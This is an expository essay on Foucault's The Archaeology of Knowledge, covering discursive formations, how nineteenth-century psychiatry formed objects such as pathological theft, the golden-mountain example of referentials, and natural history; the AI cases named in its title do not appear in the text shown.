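# Foucault's archaeology of discourse: how discourses form their objects, with AGI, superintelligence and existential risk as cases

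## The question Foucault asked in 1969

The archaeology of discourse is a way of writing the history of knowledge. The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) developed it during the 1960s and set it out most fully in *The Archæology of Knowledge* (1969), which A. M. Sheridan Smith translated into English as *The Archaeology of Knowledge and the Discourse on Language* (1972). Foucault took what people had actually said and written about madness, disease, wealth or language, and tried to state the rules that made it possible to say those things at that time. He did not ask, as historians of ideas usually do, what an author meant, who influenced him or how close he came to the truth. This work led him to the claim that made the book famous, that a discourse is a practice that systematically forms the objects it speaks of.

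That claim assumes that one can tell one discourse from another. Foucault doubted that the borders of discourses such as medicine and economics are as clear as people assume. Thomas Willis, a seventeenth-century English physician, and Jean-Martin Charcot, a French neurologist working two hundred years later, both wrote about headaches. Do their analyses belong to the same discourse, and if so, why?

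### Three histories and a book on method

By 1969 Foucault had published three large historical studies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003) summarises. *History of Madness* (1961) traced how Europeans came to regard the mad as mentally ill. Foucault argued that this view, which its supporters presented as a scientific discovery, rested on questionable social and moral commitments. He was disputing the usual account, on which reformers such as Philippe Pinel in France and the Tuke family in England had freed the mad from ignorance and brutality. *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963) covered the origins of modern clinical medicine and stayed closer to ordinary history of science. *The Order of Things* (1966), the book that made his name, examined the human sciences. It compared what scholars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries (his "Classical age") wrote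 about living things, wealth and language with the biology, economics and philology that came afterwards.

Foucault later admitted that he had done this work to some extent in the dark, and his 1969 introduction lists its faults with unusual frankness. *History of Madness* gave too large a role to what he had called an "experiment" (the French *expérience* also means "experience"), and so came close to assuming a single anonymous subject who lives through history. In the book on the clinic, he used structural analysis so often that he risked missing what was specific to his problem. *The Order of Things* explained its method so little that readers could take it for a description of whole cultures, each unified by a single spirit.

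So the new book was partly a repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a treatise that spells out the method of the earlier studies. Webb (2013), in *Foucault's Archaeology*, thinks it is more than that. *The Order of Things* had ended at an impasse, with modern thinkers treating "man" both as a thing to study and as the source of all knowledge, including knowledge of man, and unable to reconcile the two roles. Webb reads the 1969 book as an experiment in how to think once that figure has gone. Foucault supports both readings. He says he is formulating tools his earlier studies had used, and also that he wants a method free of every assumption about a founding human subject. He warns that the result does not describe exactly what he had done before. The book was his last in this vein, and in the 1970s he turned to studying power.

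### Breaks, concepts and a list of questions

Much of the method came from a French tradition in the history of science. Gaston Bachelard, who wrote his main books on the subject in the 1930s, held that scientific thought begins with a rupture. According to Kingston University's *Epistemological Break*, he saw this as a series of encounters with "epistemological obstacles", including immediate experience. On this view, the history of a science cannot be a steady accumulation of findings. Georges Canguilhem, who sponsored Foucault's doctoral thesis on madness, developed Bachelard's approach into a history of concepts. In Foucault's summary of this work, a concept not only grows sharper and more abstract over time but also passes through different theoretical settings, and the rules for using it change along the way.

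Foucault took from them an attention to discontinuity and a way to trace the history of concepts without appealing to the consciousness of the people who held them. This approach set him against phenomenology, a philosophy that flourished when he was a student and that starts from the experience of a conscious subject.

Canguilhem also criticised Foucault. In his review of *The Order of Things*, he pointed out that breaks in the sciences differ in kind: Darwin refuted the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, but Einstein did not refute Newton. He asked whether one could write the history of theoretical knowledge without some norm for recognising that difference. In June 1967 the Cercle d'épistémologie, a group of young philosophers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, put this question to Foucault along with their own, which Kingston University's *Synopsis of Michel Foucault, ‘Sur L’Archeologie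 des Sciences. A Michel Foucault’* sets out. Bachelard had found ruptures within a single science, from Galileo to Newton to Einstein, while Foucault seemed to find them only between epochs. The Cercle asked whether he meant to erase the distinction.

His reply, the "Réponse au Cercle d'épistémologie", came out in 1968 in the group's journal, the *Cahiers pour l'Analyse*. Kingston University's *Synopsis of Michel Foucault, ‘Réponse au Cercle d’épistémologie’* shows that it already contained much of the later argument, including the four rejected answers that open the book's positive part. Foucault reworked some of the text for the book. The Cercle sent a second list of questions, and the journal promised another reply, but none appeared. According to Kingston University's *Synopsis of Cercle d’épistémologie, ‘Nouvelles Questions’*, he worked his further thoughts into the book instead.

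Foucault answers Canguilhem's objection near the end of that book. He says Bachelard and Canguilhem take the finished science as their norm and describe how it freed itself from error and metaphor. The archaeologist starts earlier, when a body of talk first takes on the role of a science, and does not judge it by its scientific standing. This answer concedes a good deal, because archaeology alone cannot settle whether Einstein refuted Newton, which remains a fair question.

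### Statement, discourse, knowledge

A statement (*énoncé*), in Foucault's sense, is something that somebody has actually said or written, together with the conditions that let it exist and count as it does. In his example, the letters A, Z, E, R, T are a statement when printed in a typing manual, because there they give the order of letters that French typewriters use. The keys themselves are tools for writing statements. The printed letters are a statement even though they don't form a grammatical sentence. One sentence can also make two different statements. "Species evolve" is a different statement before and after Darwin, although the words mean the same thing, because after Darwin it relates to different propositions and possible tests.

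Foucault admits he used the word "discourse" in several senses. He settles on defining it as a group of statements that belong to a single system of formation. Clinical discourse, for example, includes a doctor's description of a patient, the prescription and the hospital's regulations.

French has two words for "knowledge", and Foucault uses them differently. *Connaissance* is a particular body of knowledge, such as biology, or a knower's relation to the thing known. *Savoir* covers the conditions that must be in place in a given period before a certain type of object can be known at all. The *savoir* of nineteenth-century psychiatry therefore includes what psychiatrists believed to be true, along with all the practices, oddities and deviations that people could discuss in psychiatric discourse, whether or not these ever gained scientific standing.

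By definition, the statements in a discourse share a system of formation, but the definition does not explain what such a system is.

### Four answers that fail

Foucault first suspends the groupings that historians inherit, including "influence", "tradition", the book and the author's collected works. He remarks that the name Nietzsche covers *Zarathustra*, the youthful autobiographies, and notebooks in which laundry bills sit among sketches for aphorisms. Somebody had to decide that all this makes one body of work. Foucault says that such groupings need a justification, not that they are illusions. He still starts from familiar disciplines, but only to ask what holds each one together.

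The most natural answer, which Foucault rejects, is that statements belong together when they are about the same object. Psychopathology would then consist of statements about madness. He objects, first, that historians cannot consult madness itself to learn what people could have said about it, because mental illness, in his view, took shape in all the statements that named, divided, explained and judged it. Second, the statements do not share one object. The madness in medical writings of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries differs from the madness in court sentences and police measures, and the illnesses changed again between Pinel, around 1800, and the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler a century later. "We are not dealing with the same madmen," Foucault writes. Narrowing the topic to melancholia or neurosis does not help, because those who wrote about each also transformed it.

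A reader may well object that perhaps doctors and magistrates were describing one condition all along, some of them badly, and only the descriptions varied. Foucault needs his first reason to rule this out, and that reason is much more contentious than his second. But he doesn't need to rule it out for his immediate purpose. Even if there was a single condition, it would not distinguish medical discourse from other kinds, because the doctor's case notes and the police order would both be about it.

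Nineteenth-century medicine had also seemed to Foucault to have a common style, a constant way of describing the visible body with the same vocabulary and metaphors. He gave up this idea because description was only part of what doctors produced. Clinical discourse consisted just as much of hypotheses about life and death, ethical choices, decisions about treatment, institutional rules and models for teaching, and the descriptions made no sense apart from these. The way doctors described the body also changed. They went from looking, listening and touching to using microscopes and laboratory tests, and files and instruments took over part of the recording that a physician had once done in person. If a fixed code of description defined this medicine, it would have stopped being a single discourse as soon as it appeared.

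A shared set of concepts seems a more promising basis for the unity of a discipline like grammar. The grammarians of Port-Royal, a French school of the seventeenth century, used a small set of concepts. They held that every sentence expresses a judgement, that the verb functions as the logician's "is", and that a word is the sign of a representation. Some later concepts, such as Nicolas Beauzée's eighteenth-century notion of the complement, were compatible with these, but others were not, such as the idea that sounds had an expressive value of their own at the origin of language, or that a verb is merely the name of an action. If unity required coherent concepts, eighteenth-century grammar would be a false unity. Foucault drops this test and examines how incompatible concepts could appear within the same field.

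Foucault's last argument is that the persistence of a theme doesn't unify a discourse either, and he gives two examples. The idea that species evolve runs from Benoît de Maillet and Diderot in the eighteenth century to Darwin in the nineteenth, but it belongs to two different discourses. The earlier writers had in mind a continuous series of related species, whether laid down at the start or built up over time, while the later ones dealt with separate groups and with how an organism interacts with its environment. In economics, Foucault finds two opposed themes within one discourse. François Quesnay and the Physiocrats, who gave farmland first place in the economy, disagreed outright with the writers Foucault calls "utilitarists", but both camps defined coinage, explained prices and calculated labour costs in the same way. From these shared concepts, one could explain the formation of value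 either by exchange or by payment for the day's work. This is probably the tidiest of the four arguments, since it shows that a common theme is neither necessary nor sufficient for a discourse.

### A system of dispersion

In each attempt, Foucault looked for something uniform and found several objects, several ways of speaking, concepts that clash, and choices between rival theories. He proposes describing this scatter instead of treating it as a failure. The objects of psychopathology differ from one another, but they may still appear in a certain order, exclude one another, or change together. In medicine, he would describe how a bedside observation, a laboratory result and a hospital regulation could exist side by side, how far each depended on the others, and what replaced what.

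He calls such a pattern a "system of dispersion". A *discursive formation* exists wherever one can find this sort of regularity among objects, types of statement, concepts or theoretical choices. He says he chose the term for convenience, because words like "science", "theory" and "ideology" already carry too many assumptions. The *rules of formation* are the conditions under which those elements come to exist, coexist, persist, change and disappear in a given discourse. They differ from the rules of grammar, which allow an unlimited number of sentences, most of which nobody will ever utter. Foucault wants to know how people came to make one particular statement and no other in its place.

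The definition is loose, and looser than the 1968 version, in which Foucault asked for one system governing the objects, one governing the ways of speaking, one network of concepts and one field of possible choices. In the book he asks only for a regularity, which may take the form of order, correlation, position, functioning or transformation, and he doesn't say how much of any of these is enough. The chapter also doesn't show that the four candidates are the only ones. A common purpose, such as healing the sick, is an obvious fifth, and he does not try it. Later in the book he gives some support for the four by matching them to four features of every statement: a domain of possible objects, a position for a speaker, a surrounding field of other statements, and a material form that allows repetition.

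Foucault also acknowledges the risk that discursive formations will not coincide with medicine, grammar or economics as people know them. His work on madness had already found such a case. Psychiatry became a discipline only at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and Foucault found no equivalent in the two hundred years before, when doctors dealt with mania and melancholia in passing while discussing fevers, the humours or the brain. Yet he found a regular way of speaking about madness across medical books, administrative regulations, literature, religious casuistry and projects for putting the poor to work. A historian who started from psychiatry and looked for earlier versions of it would have had no reason to group those texts together.

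## How a discourse forms its objects

Foucault (1969) had given up the idea that a discourse has one object, so he had to explain how it comes to have many. He does so in the chapter "The Formation of Objects", where he also first tries to give the notion of a rule of formation some content. For him, an object of discourse is whatever people speaking within a discourse can name, describe, classify and judge. Hallucination and the criminal impulse, for example, are objects of psychiatric discourse. He leaves the separate question of whether anything in the world corresponds to these names until near the end of the chapter.

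Foucault develops the argument through one case, psychopathology from the start of the nineteenth century onwards. He starts there for two reasons. Around that time, the authorities began to confine the mad in psychiatric hospitals. Historians can also trace several present-day notions back to writers of that generation, such as Pinel, his pupil Étienne Esquirol and the German psychiatrist Johann Heinroth. Paranoia goes back to monomania, a madness limited to one idea or impulse, and the intelligence quotient goes back to the early notion of imbecility. Such links are hard to trace before 1800. Foucault thinks any matches between the work of André du Laurens, a French physician of about 1600, and Bleuler's are coincidental.

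After this break, psychopathologists dealt with many things. Some, such as hallucinations and speech disorders, had already passed for signs of madness, although doctors had described them differently. Others came from areas that earlier writers on madness had not used: minor oddities of behaviour, sexual deviations, hypnosis, lesions of the nervous system and crime. Few were stable. Doctors named, redefined and disputed them, and sometimes dropped them. Foucault asks what rule governed their appearance and disappearance. As Webb points out, he can't find that rule in a history of psychopathology, because such a history takes for granted the discipline and objects he wants to explain.

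### Settings, authorities and schemes

Foucault begins with the places where a difference first shows up as something that needs explaining, which he calls *surfaces of emergence*. For nineteenth-century psychiatry these were probably the family, a person's immediate social circle, the workplace and the religious community. Each has norms and tolerates some deviation from them, up to a threshold beyond which people want the deviant person out. Their members had their own words for madness and ways of rejecting it, and they passed on to doctors at least the job of explaining it, if not always of curing it. A family might put up for years with an uncle who talks to himself, then send for a doctor when he starts to threaten the neighbours.

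None of these settings was new, but Foucault thinks that art, sexuality and the penal system also began to work in this way during the nineteenth century. Psychiatrists began, for the first time, to observe and analyse sexual behaviour that broke customary prohibitions. In the penal system, people had earlier separated madness carefully from crime and treated it as an excuse. After the celebrated "homicidal monomanias", in which a seemingly sane person had killed for no discernible reason, crime itself began to look like a deviance more or less akin to madness.

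Webb adds that such settings have no common scale. Two kinds of conduct that a family regards as nearly the same may differ widely when they appear in art, so a shared name is not enough to match objects from different settings.

Somebody must also have the standing to say what madness is and where it stops. Foucault calls those who have it *authorities of delimitation*, and in the nineteenth century the most important was medicine. He uses "medicine" to mean an institution with its own rules, the members of a profession, a body of knowledge, and a standing that the public, the law and the government recognised. Lawyers also helped define madness, through their notions of excuse, extenuating circumstances, the crime of passion and danger to society. Religious authorities separated mystical experience from illness. Foucault also includes critics of literature and art, who were coming to treat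 a work less as an object of taste than as a language to interpret, in which they could detect the author's tricks of expression.

According to Webb, a body needs only two things to qualify as an authority of this kind: it must be able to do the job, and others must accept and take up what it does. This criterion is minimal but practical, because a historian can find out whose definitions courts, hospitals and newspapers adopted without first deciding whose were correct.

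*Grids of specification* are the schemes by which psychiatrists divided madness into kinds and related those kinds to one another. Foucault lists four. The first is the soul, pictured as a hierarchy of faculties that partly overlap. The second is the body, a three-dimensional volume of organs that depend on and communicate with one another. The third is the individual's life history, with its phases, its traces of the past and its repetitions. The fourth is the set of correlations between the nervous system and the mind, in which causes could run in a circle. The scheme a doctor used affected what he was dealing with. A man given to sudden rages has a weak will under the scheme of the soul, may have a lesion under that of the body, and is repeating something that happened to him long ago under that of the life history. Each scheme would group him with different patients.

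### How crime became a psychiatric object

Foucault then says that this account is inadequate, for two reasons. First, the settings and authorities do not supply finished objects that psychiatrists only have to label. Families do not decide who is mad and then present the patients for analysis, and courts do not identify the paranoia behind a murder and then hand the murderer over. If they did, a discourse would be only a place where people set down objects that others had made. Second, he has listed separate factors without explaining how the family is related to the court, how the court is related to the theory of the faculties, or why there are three headings rather than some other number, so the list does not yet describe a system of formation.

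To correct both faults, Foucault looks at the relations between the items on the list, using crime as his example. From Esquirol onwards, psychiatrists discussed homicide and suicide, crimes of passion, sexual offences, certain forms of theft, and vagrancy. Through these they arrived at further objects, including heredity, self-punishing behaviour, perversions and criminal impulses. Foucault considers two familiar explanations for this and finds both insufficient.

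One explanation is that psychiatrists noticed a resemblance between criminal and pathological behaviour, or the classic signs of derangement in some delinquents. Foucault doesn't deny that they did, but he wants to know what made these "discoveries" possible, and how they could lead to others that took them up, corrected them or disproved them. He is right to ask, because even an observant doctor can't find signs of derangement in prisoners without access to them, a reason to look for such signs and colleagues who know what to do with the result.

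The other explanation is social. Historians might point to the norms of bourgeois society, stricter policing, a new penal code, the introduction of extenuating circumstances or a rise in crime. Foucault grants that all these processes were at work, but says they could not by themselves form objects for psychiatric discourse. More arrests, for example, would not make theft a symptom. But he goes too far when he calls this kind of explanation "irrelevant", because a few lines later he includes several of the same factors, including penal categories and police work, among the relations he accepts.

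He lists five of these relations but names no trial or patient to illustrate them. Suppose, for example, that in the 1840s the Paris police arrest a prosperous woman who has stolen ribbons she could easily have bought.

The first relation connects the legal categories of offence and degrees of diminished responsibility to the psychological scheme of faculties, aptitudes, stages of development and types of character. It makes a remark about the woman's will or temperament relevant to how far the court should hold her responsible.

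The second relation is between two kinds of decision. The doctor fully accepts the judges' right to define the crime, establish its circumstances and fix the punishment it deserves. But he reserves the right to analyse where the act came from and to determine how responsible she was. Foucault calls this relation "really complex". It is complex because the doctor leaves the punishment to the judges, yet the sentence may depend on his judgement of her responsibility.

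Third, two ways of collecting facts come into contact. Magistrates and police interrogate and investigate. Doctors use a medical questionnaire, a clinical examination, a search for antecedents and an account of the patient's life. Foucault describes both as filters, since each lets through only some facts. The police have no use for the fact that a suspect's aunt died in an asylum, but a doctor records it in the patient's file, and the court can then learn of it.

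The fourth relation is between norms and symptoms. Families, sexual morality and the penal law set standards for how people should behave, and psychiatrists have a table of pathological symptoms and the illnesses they indicate. When somebody connects the two, breaking a rule can count as a sign of disease, so the woman's theft becomes evidence about her health as well as her honesty.

Finally, she might be sent to a hospital or a prison. The hospital confines people for treatment and has criteria of cure, while the prison confines them for punishment and has criteria such as good conduct and improvement. Because both exist and both are supposed to change the people they hold, it makes sense to ask which one she belongs in.

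With all five in place, a doctor can examine pathological theft, a judge can ask about it, and another doctor can dismiss it as nonsense. No single person or institution had to invent it. The same relations also produce other objects for doctors to discuss, such as arson, suicide or inherited vice.

Foucault gives little evidence that these five relations are the right ones. He cites no medical treatise or court record in the chapter to support them, and the question he asked of his first list, why this enumeration and not another, also applies to this one. He does set conditions for saying that one has found a discursive formation, at least for its objects. The analyst must be able to establish such a group of relations and show where any particular object fits in it. The group must also be able to give rise to mutually exclusive objects, at the same time or one after another, without having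 to change.

That last condition is the most informative. Suppose one psychiatrist says the ribbon thief has a monomania, and another replies that there is no such illness and that she has inherited a defective constitution. Their diagnoses are incompatible, but both doctors treat her theft as something with a medical origin, look into her family and expect the court to care about the answer. Foucault would therefore place them in the same discourse.

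Foucault also says that as psychiatrists' views change, only the relation between the surfaces on which objects appear, are delimited and are specified stays the same. The objects, the domain they make up, the point at which they emerge and even the way doctors characterise them all change. But whether a relation has stayed the same depends on how finely one describes it. "Judges consult doctors about responsibility" has been true for two centuries, while a description of who consults whom, about which offences and with what effect on the sentence would have needed many revisions. Webb makes the difficulty worse by observing that any new object is likely to affect the relations that let it emerge. Foucault gives no rule for choosing the level of detail, and without one, the claim that a system of formation is stable is hard to test.

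### Three kinds of relation

"Relation" has to do a great deal of work in this account, and Foucault divides it into three kinds.

*Primary relations* hold between institutions, techniques and social forms, whatever anyone says about them. Foucault's example is the link between the bourgeois family and how the courts worked in the nineteenth century, which a historian could study without reference to psychiatry. *Secondary relations* are those that people describe within the discourse. What nineteenth-century psychiatrists said about the connection between the family and criminality, for example, did not reproduce the real dependencies. *Discursive relations* are those that must be in place for psychiatrists to have such a subject at all, such as the link between the police investigation and the medical questionnaire.

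A single remark can involve all three kinds of relation. Suppose a psychiatrist writes that thieves come from disorderly homes. His sentence states a secondary relation. The primary relations are the ones that actually hold between homes and theft, and he may be wrong about them. Discursive relations allow him to treat a thief as a patient whose home belongs in the diagnosis. He probably never thinks about these relations and would not need to mention them.

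Webb uses this division to explain why a discursive formation need not coincide with a discipline. On this account, "psychopathology" is a name for a collection of secondary relations, that is, for what its practitioners could say at a given time, whereas discursive relations formed their objects.

Foucault places discursive relations "at the limit of discourse". They are not inside it, because they don't connect words or concepts or arrange propositions into an argument. Nor are they outside it, as a force that compels people to say certain things. He first writes that they offer discourse its objects, then corrects himself, since one can only offer what already exists. He says instead that they determine which connections speakers have to establish to name, analyse, classify or explain a given object. This is why he calls discourse a practice. Doctors and magistrates make such connections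 by filling in questionnaires, writing reports and admitting patients, as well as by composing sentences.

The distinction between primary and discursive relations is less firm than it looks. The relation between hospital and prison seems clearly primary, since it links two institutions, yet Foucault lists it among the relations that form psychiatric objects. His best answer would be that he sorts relations by the part they play. He introduces the five on his list as relations "adopted for use in psychiatric discourse", so the link between hospital and prison could be primary for a historian of institutions and discursive in so far as psychiatrists relied on it. He also says that the problem is to describe how the three kinds of relation affect one another, but he doesn't attempt this in the chapter.

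The relations are therefore not part of the object's make-up. One could list everything that allowed doctors to speak of criminal impulses without learning what a criminal impulse is, because the list explains how that object could appear beside others and differ from them. It also follows that people cannot speak of just anything at any time, since for Foucault an object exists "under the positive conditions of a complex group of relations". He rejects a common picture of science in which the object was there all along and only prejudice or poor instruments kept people from seeing it. The object, he writes, "does not await in limbo" for someone to set it free. Webb suspects that Foucault is thinking of Bachelard's epistemological obstacles here.

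Webb accepts that psychiatric objects are constructed but resists the conclusion that they are therefore not quite real. He thinks "constructed" misleads if it suggests that an object is unnecessary, or that people could make it vanish by talking differently. His model is the French philosopher Jean Cavaillès, who held that mathematicians construct their objects by operating on earlier concepts and objects, rather than finding or inventing them. The result depends on a particular history but is still real. The comparison helps show that an object can have a history without being a fiction. It is less helpful with the ribbon thief, because she existed before the diagnosis, and a doctor could be wrong about her in a way that has no obvious counterpart in mathematics.

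### Neither things nor words

Foucault answers the complaint that he has lost sight of the patient by saying that he was never writing about her. Archaeology, he says, does not interpret discourse in order to write a "history of the referent", the referent being the thing in the world, if any, that a word refers to. He isn't trying to find out who was mad in a given period, what their madness consisted in or whether their disturbances were the ones doctors know today. Nor does he ask whether witches were mad people whom their persecutors failed to recognise, or whether doctors wrongly treated mystical experience as an illness.

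Foucault is partly criticising himself here. In a footnote he says he is writing against an explicit theme of his own book on madness, especially of its preface. That theme is the attempt to reconstruct madness as it first appeared to some primitive experience, before discourse organised and distorted it.

He then makes a concession that readers easily miss because the lines after it are so emphatic. A history of the referent "is no doubt possible", he writes, and he does not want to rule out in advance others' efforts to recover experiences that came before discourse. He wants "to dispense with 'things'" and replace them with the regular formation of objects that emerge only in discourse. If we read this with the concession, he is saying what an archaeologist will leave out of an explanation, but if we read it with his claim that an object does not exist before its conditions do, he seems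 to be making a claim about what exists. Commentators disagree about which he meant.

Foucault leaves out things, but he does not return to studying words instead. He isn't asking what "melancholia" meant in a particular period, or how psychiatrists contrasted "psychosis" with "neurosis". He says such inquiries are legitimate but would not show how criminality could become a matter for medical expertise. The case of the ribbon thief supports his point, since the dictionary definition of theft could have stayed the same while doctors began to testify about thieves.

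The French title of *The Order of Things* was *Les Mots et les choses* ("Words and Things"). Foucault now remarks that this title names a serious problem but was ironic for that book. The book led to a different task, which is to treat discourses "as practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak", and no longer as groups of signs that refer to contents. People often quote this phrase without the chapter that explains it. A practice, here, is the activity of connecting courts, clinics, questionnaires and norms. It forms objects systematically because it depends on a stable group of relations rather than on the ingenuity of individual doctors. The objects are topics that people can diagnose and argue about, such as pathological theft and the criminal impulse.

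Foucault adds that discourses consist of signs, but that people do more with discourses than use signs to designate things. He wants to describe this "more". The claim that discourses form their objects sounds less extravagant after the psychiatric example than it does alone. By connecting legal and medical procedures in certain ways, doctors and magistrates made it possible to discuss a theft as the symptom of an illness. Rival readings differ on whether "form" has to mean anything stronger than this.

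### The golden mountain

Later in the book, Foucault considers what a psychiatrist's statement relates to if it does not get its place in the discourse from a thing in the world. He does this while explaining what makes a series of signs into a statement, using the logicians' example "The golden mountain is in California."

The usual treatment of this sentence goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. According to Epoché Magazine's *frege foucault on the conditions of thought*, Frege held that a sentence can be true or false only if the name in the subject position refers to something. "Darwin often expressed his homesickness while he sailed on the Beagle" can be true or false because Darwin existed. "The golden mountain" refers to nothing, so the sentence about it is neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell disagreed and counted such sentences as false. Foucault starts from Frege's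 view and asks whether a statement refers to nothing whenever its proposition lacks a referent.

Foucault answers that this gets the order wrong, because we must know what kind of statement we are dealing with before we can say that the golden mountain does not exist. If a sentence about the mountain occurs in a geography book, the lack of such a mountain counts against it. In a novel, the imaginary world may allow for a mountain of gold, and the sentence can be right or wrong about that world. Likewise, "The present king of France is bald" lacks a referent only if we take it to be about contemporary history. As Webb notes, the speaker could instead mean an actor in a play.

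Every statement has what Foucault calls a correlate, even when there is no referent. For the statement that the mountain is in California, the correlate is the group of domains in which such an object could appear and such a relation could hold. It is neither the mountain, real or imaginary, nor the fact that would make the proposition true, the mountain's being in California. For the geographer, these domains include one of material things with observable properties and one of places with coordinates and distances. For the novelist, they may be a domain of invented things whose properties nobody can check, and a time different from the one in which the author writes. Foucault calls this correlate the statement's *referential*, and says it consists of "laws of possibility, rules of existence" for whatever the statement names or describes.

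Meaning works in the same way. "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is a standard example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. Foucault says that to call it meaningless, one must already have decided that it has to do with visible reality, and that it doesn't describe a dream, belong to a poem or convey a coded message. Webb gives a more everyday example, "The estate is too small". The speaker may be talking about land or about money, and different facts would show that the estate was too small in each case.

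Foucault used the term "referential" somewhat differently when he introduced it in his 1968 reply to the Cercle d'épistémologie. According to Kingston University's synopsis, he applied it there to a whole group of statements, so the only referential of statements about madness was the system that distributed their various objects. The synopsis adds that there is no object outside discourse, which is a stronger claim than the golden mountain example can support. In the book, the referential belongs to the single statement and makes it possible to ask whether the proposition has a referent, which would be pointless if the answer were always no.

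The example also shows how archaeology can deal with objects that turn out not to exist. When an expert told a court that the accused suffered from homicidal monomania, his statement had a definite referential, the domain of illnesses that a medical examination could reveal and that might diminish responsibility for a crime. Within this domain, doctors could argue about whether the accused had the illness and, eventually, whether anybody had ever had it. Doctors who denied that the illness existed needed the domain as much as those who believed in it. The same would apply to something that does not exist yet, such as a machine nobody has built.

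Foucault overstates his case when he writes that the correlate alone determines, definitively, whether a proposition has a referent. The correlate determines only what would count as a referent. Once a reader has taken the sentence about the golden mountain as geography, the reader knows what sort of thing would have to be there, how large it might be and how a surveyor would look for it. Somebody would still have to look in California to learn whether the mountain is there.

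## Speakers, concepts and theories

In the three chapters after "The Formation of Objects", Foucault turns to *enunciative modalities* (ways of making statements), concepts, and theories, which he calls *strategies*. A surveyor who goes to California to look for the golden mountain also needs other geographers to accept her as someone whose report counts. She has to write the report in terms they use, and she may use a theory about where gold forms to choose which hills to climb. Foucault had already argued that no single style, set of concepts or theme holds a discourse together, so in each chapter he looks for relations that could produce the variety he had found.

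### Who speaks as a doctor, and from where

Nineteenth-century doctors described symptoms, wrote up patients' lives, reasoned by analogy, calculated statistics and ran experiments. Foucault wants to know what links these ways of speaking, and he begins by asking who has the right to use them. A doctor's status depends on his training and on the law. It also depends on his dealings with judges, officials and priests, on how he is paid, and on whether a private patient or society has called him in. A neighbour may correctly say that a child has measles, but her remark is not a diagnosis. Foucault even ties the healing power of medical statements to the speaker's standing. He thinks this standing changed profoundly at the end of the eighteenth century, when industrial societies began to treat the health of the population as an economic norm.

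Foucault also names four places from which the doctor speaks. In the hospital, a ranked staff watches patients constantly and can count cases. In private practice, the doctor sees fewer patients and observes them less systematically, but knows their families and surroundings. The laboratory provides general truths about the body and some of the signs used in diagnosis. The "library" includes treatises, published case histories and statistics from public bodies. Webb illustrates why the place matters by contrasting a doctor's report on a notepad with the same doctor's report on headed paper with the hospital's stamp.

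The relative importance of these places changed. Eighteenth-century doctors expected a disease to show its true nature in its natural environment, which they saw in private practice, and the hospital came second. In the nineteenth century the hospital became the place where they could compare many cases and discount what was peculiar to each. A disease then appeared as an average process with a typical course. The laboratory became part of everyday medicine, and documents gained authority as books and tradition lost it.

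Finally, the doctor takes various positions toward what he talks about. He can question, listen, look or touch. Instruments let him move from symptoms to organs, then to tissues and cells. He also has a position in a network of information, since he teaches students, receives other doctors' observations and sends in figures of his own.

Foucault considers several familiar explanations for why clinical medicine took shape around 1800, and he rejects most of them because the developments they cite came earlier. Doctors had performed autopsies long before. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the Italian anatomist Giovanni Battista Morgagni was already looking for the causes of disease in the organs, and Austria and Italy had had teaching hospitals for some decades. Foucault also rejects the idea that clinical medicine began with the French anatomist Xavier Bichat's concept of tissue, but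 gives no reason. In his view, the novelty was the relation that medical discourse established between the doctor's status, the places he spoke from and his ways of observing.

The dates show that autopsy, the search for lesions and the teaching hospital were not enough individually, but not why doctors connected them when they did. Foucault expressly sets aside what shifted doctors' interests or whose example they followed, so he describes the change without explaining it.

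A doctor may question a patient in the morning, read a slide at noon and advise a magistrate in the evening, and Foucault argues that no single consciousness behind these activities accounts for how they fit together. He therefore speaks of the subject's "dispersion". In a footnote he regrets the phrase "medical gaze", which he had made famous in *The Birth of the Clinic*, presumably because it suggests one observer looking from one place. Lecourt (2014) goes further in *Sur l’archéologie du savoir (à propos de Michel Foucault)*, a Marxist reading from when *The Archaeology of Knowledge* was Foucault's latest book. For Lecourt, a discursive "practice" consists of rules that exist materially and bind anyone who takes part, and is not something a subject does. Webb adds that Foucault remained interested in people, since he went on asking how individuals become subjects.

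### How naturalists arranged their statements

The concepts of eighteenth-century grammar puzzled Foucault because they contradicted one another yet seemed to belong together. He proposes describing how people organised the statements in which concepts appear, rather than deducing the concepts from one another. His main example is natural history in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the study of plants, animals and minerals before biology existed as a science.

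Naturalists of this period kept some sixteenth-century concepts, such as genus and species, but used them differently, and they added others, such as structure. Foucault thinks the change in the order of their statements was more important. A naturalist with an unfamiliar plant described what he saw, divided the plant into distinct features, picked out those that characterised it and classified it. This sequence determined how observations related to general principles, and what a writer could treat as seen, deduced or probable.

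Foucault also distinguishes three fields in which statements coexist with other statements. The *field of presence* contains everything said elsewhere that a discourse accepts as true, discusses, criticises or rejects. In the sixteenth century, the Italian naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi gathered into one text on monsters what people had seen, what they had heard and passed on, and what poets had imagined. Later naturalists used other criteria to choose what to include.

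The *field of concomitance* contains statements about other subjects that the discourse uses as analogies, models, premises or higher authorities. For Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish botanist, and for Buffon, these statements came from cosmology, the history of the earth, theology, biblical interpretation and mathematics. Genesis, for example, could limit what a naturalist could say about the age of a fossil even if he did not write about it.

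The *field of memory* holds statements that nobody accepts or debates any more, but people can still trace how later statements descend from them or break with them. From the time of the French botanist Joseph Pitton de Tournefort, around 1700, natural history had a small field of memory compared with modern biology's. In the Renaissance, the field of memory hardly differed from the field of presence, so a naturalist still had to deal with nearly everything on record about an animal.

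Foucault then lists what people may do to statements, which he calls *procedures of intervention*. Naturalists rewrote running descriptions as tables. Linnaeus and the French botanist Michel Adanson worked towards a partly artificial language for recording plants. Others applied a way of characterising plants to animals. Naturalists also changed the range within which descriptions of structure were valid, narrowing it between Tournefort and Linnaeus and widening it between Buffon and the botanist Jussieu. Adanson rearranged existing natural characterisations within a scheme he had worked out in the abstract.

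Foucault admits that these elements are a mixed lot. Some are logical, some rhetorical, and some much older than natural history. He identifies a particular discourse by how its elements are linked, for instance by how the techniques of rewriting depend on the order of description. Webb grants that closer inspection keeps revealing more detail and no unifying principle, but he thinks this is not a problem as long as dispersion can itself count as a form of organisation. But Foucault hardly says what the links in natural history were. He lists many elements and asserts that they are connected, and a reader would need to go back to *The Order of Things* to check.

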